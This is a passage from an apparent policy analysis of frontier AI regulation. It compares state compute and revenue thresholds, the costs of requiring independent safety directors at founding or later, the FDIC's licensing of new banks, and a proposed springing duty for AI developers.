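Both states require developers above the computing threshold to report serious incidents, and to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens lives. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. They can change the plan, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In the EU, developers above the computing threshold must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. The EU also has lighter duties, such as documentation, for smaller general-purpose models.

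Davis Polk (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. By October, Illinois had become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A company reaches these thresholds long after founding. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, more than Anthropic raised in its Series A. Training one at the EU's lower threshold would still cost about $14 million. By then, a startup would normally have outside investors, quite possibly some with vetoes.

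A company can reach the revenue threshold even later. Safe Superintelligence, for example, planned to sell nothing until it had built its one product. A lab like that could raise billions of dollars and train a huge model without ever becoming subject to the most extensive requirements. If a large company bought the lab, however, the parent's revenue would count toward the threshold from the first day.

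California's legislators chose this timing to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", as they wrote in the law, though they accepted that those companies' models may need further legislation one day. A late start does little harm for testing and reporting, because those duties take up a smaller share of a company's budget as it grows. It matters more for control of the board, which the law leaves to companies, although large developers must describe their "internal governance practices".

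Fixed thresholds also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set for today's most advanced models will eventually apply to small companies that can't afford to comply. If the price of computing fell by half every two years, the $139 million model would cost about $35 million after four years. Ball would rather regulate the company than the model, so that the rules also cover its research and internal practices. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027, which could keep the threshold from reaching ordinary startups.

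Federal policy may override state AI laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would suspend state laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A state that required safety directors at founding would risk a conflict with the federal government over companies, most of which pose no danger.

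### The cost of reaching the right companies

Suppose 1,000 AI startups open in a year and three of them eventually build models at the frontier. A law requires each startup to have an independent safety director from the beginning. Setup costs $10,000 in legal fees, and the director costs $40,000 a year. Over five years, each startup pays $210,000 and together they pay $210 million, which is $70 million for each of the three companies the law was meant to reach.

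If the law applies only when a company reaches the frontier, the 997 companies that never do pay nothing. The three that do may each have to spend $5 million on lawyers, a shareholder vote and negotiations with investors. That is a hundred times more than a founder would want to spend on a clause, but a fourteenth of the cost per company under the other rule.

The comparison leaves out any benefit of having the director early. To justify the extra $65 million per company, an early director would have to do $65 million more good than a late one, for instance by reducing the chance of a $10 billion accident by a further 0.65 percentage points. That is possible, since a director who has been there from the start may know the staff better and get information more easily. But most of the danger comes after a company has reached the threshold, when it would have a director under either rule.

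The result also depends heavily on how many startups the founding rule covers. If regulators could identify 20 companies that planned to train very large models, and the three were among them, the rule would cost only $1.4 million for each of the three. But founders change their plans, and any who disliked the rule could describe their company as something else.

### Four designs for a rule

| Design | When it applies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
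|---|---|---|---|
| Rule at founding | When the company incorporates | No investors have to agree | Nearly all the companies it covers are irrelevant |
| Springing duty | When the company passes a funding or computing threshold | Investors know about it before they buy | Companies may try to stay below the threshold |
| Condition of listing | Before the company sells shares to the public | The company wants something that the authorities can withhold | Some companies list late or never |
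| Licence | Before the company opens, or before it trains or releases a large model | The regulator can refuse permission | It may keep out new competitors |

Founders could avoid a rule requiring safety structures at founding if only one state adopted it. If Delaware required a safety director, a new company could incorporate in Nevada, as xAI did. A rule based on where a company does business is harder to avoid. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, wherever the company is incorporated.

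Requiring safety structures as a condition of listing would be well timed, because investors' special vetoes usually end at the IPO anyway. Regulators would also have leverage, as the attorneys general did when OpenAI wanted to restructure. But Anthropic's models had been in wide use for years by the time it listed. OpenAI has put off its listing, and a demanding condition would give it another reason to wait. Google and Meta listed long ago, so a condition on new listings wouldn't apply to them. Congress would probably have to act as well, because a court has held that the SEC can't set shareholders' voting rights on its own authority.

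### What happened with licences for new banks

American regulators already impose conditions on new banks. Before the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures a new bank's deposits, it considers the bank's capital, its prospects, and its managers' character and fitness. The FDIC has generally required new banks to keep core capital of at least 8% of their assets for their first three years. New banks must also follow an approved business plan and ask before making a major change to it.

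After many young banks failed in the financial crisis, in 2009 the FDIC extended this period from three years to seven for the state banks it supervises. It restored the three-year period in 2016.

In the meantime, the number of new banks fell from more than 100 a year to less than one. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich 2014), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, modeled bank entry between 1976 and 2013. The model implied that low interest rates and a weak economy, which made banking less profitable, would have caused at least 75% of the fall even without the new regulation that many bankers blamed. The number of new banks also stayed far below its old level in the years after the FDIC shortened the period again, which fits this conclusion.

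A loss of up to 25 new banks a year would still be substantial. A similar effect in AI could be worse, because there are so few leading developers that blocking one new company might noticeably reduce competition. Existing companies can also afford compliance staff that newcomers can't, so requiring a licence might protect the companies that the regulator most needs to control.

AI needs the opposite timing from bank licensing. The FDIC is strictest in a bank's first years, when the bank is most likely to fail, and the special conditions then end. An AI startup is least dangerous in its first years, so a licence to train or release a very large model would fit the risk better than a licence to open a company. The Senate draft's power to block models resembles a training or release licence.

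The FDIC also offers banks something valuable in return, since few customers would trust a new bank without deposit insurance. Ball proposes a similar exchange for AI. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers who opted in, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. A certifier could require developers to have a safety director. However, the protection would remove one of the developers' reasons to be careful, and the least careful companies might not apply.

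### A duty that everyone can see coming

For control of the board, a springing duty written into law looks better than the other three designs. Legislators could announce today that any company will need an independent safety director once it has raised $200 million or started training a model above 10²⁶ operations. The duty would not apply to ordinary startups. Investors in more ambitious companies would know about it and could pay less for their shares, so those companies would get much of the benefit of an early commitment without their founders having to make one.

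Investors' consent would also be easier to get than when a founder acts alone. Investors could still vote against the charter amendment, but the company would then have to stop training large models, which would usually hurt them more than accepting the director would. Companies already past the threshold when the law took effect would need a transition period, and the law would have to settle any conflict with the stock exchanges' voting rules.

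Companies would try to avoid the thresholds, perhaps by splitting a project between two firms or by training a model in stages. The state laws already address some of this by counting the revenue of affiliated companies together and including later rounds of training in a model's total computing power. Setting thresholds for both money raised and computing power would also cover labs with no revenue.

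The director's powers should stay modest at first. One director with the right to see test results and hire outside experts would burden a company much less than handing a majority of the board to guardians, and would do less damage if the regulator had chosen the wrong kind of person. Legislators could add seats at higher thresholds if the arrangement worked.

Weiss would still want regulators to look beyond the board and identify whom the company can't operate without. New York has made a small start by requiring large private developers to name everyone who owns at least 5% of them. Large listed developers have to name only owners of 50% or more, so many could leave the list empty. Neither list would include a cloud supplier that could switch off the company's servers but owned no shares. A safety director would need to see the supply and financing contracts as well as the test results.
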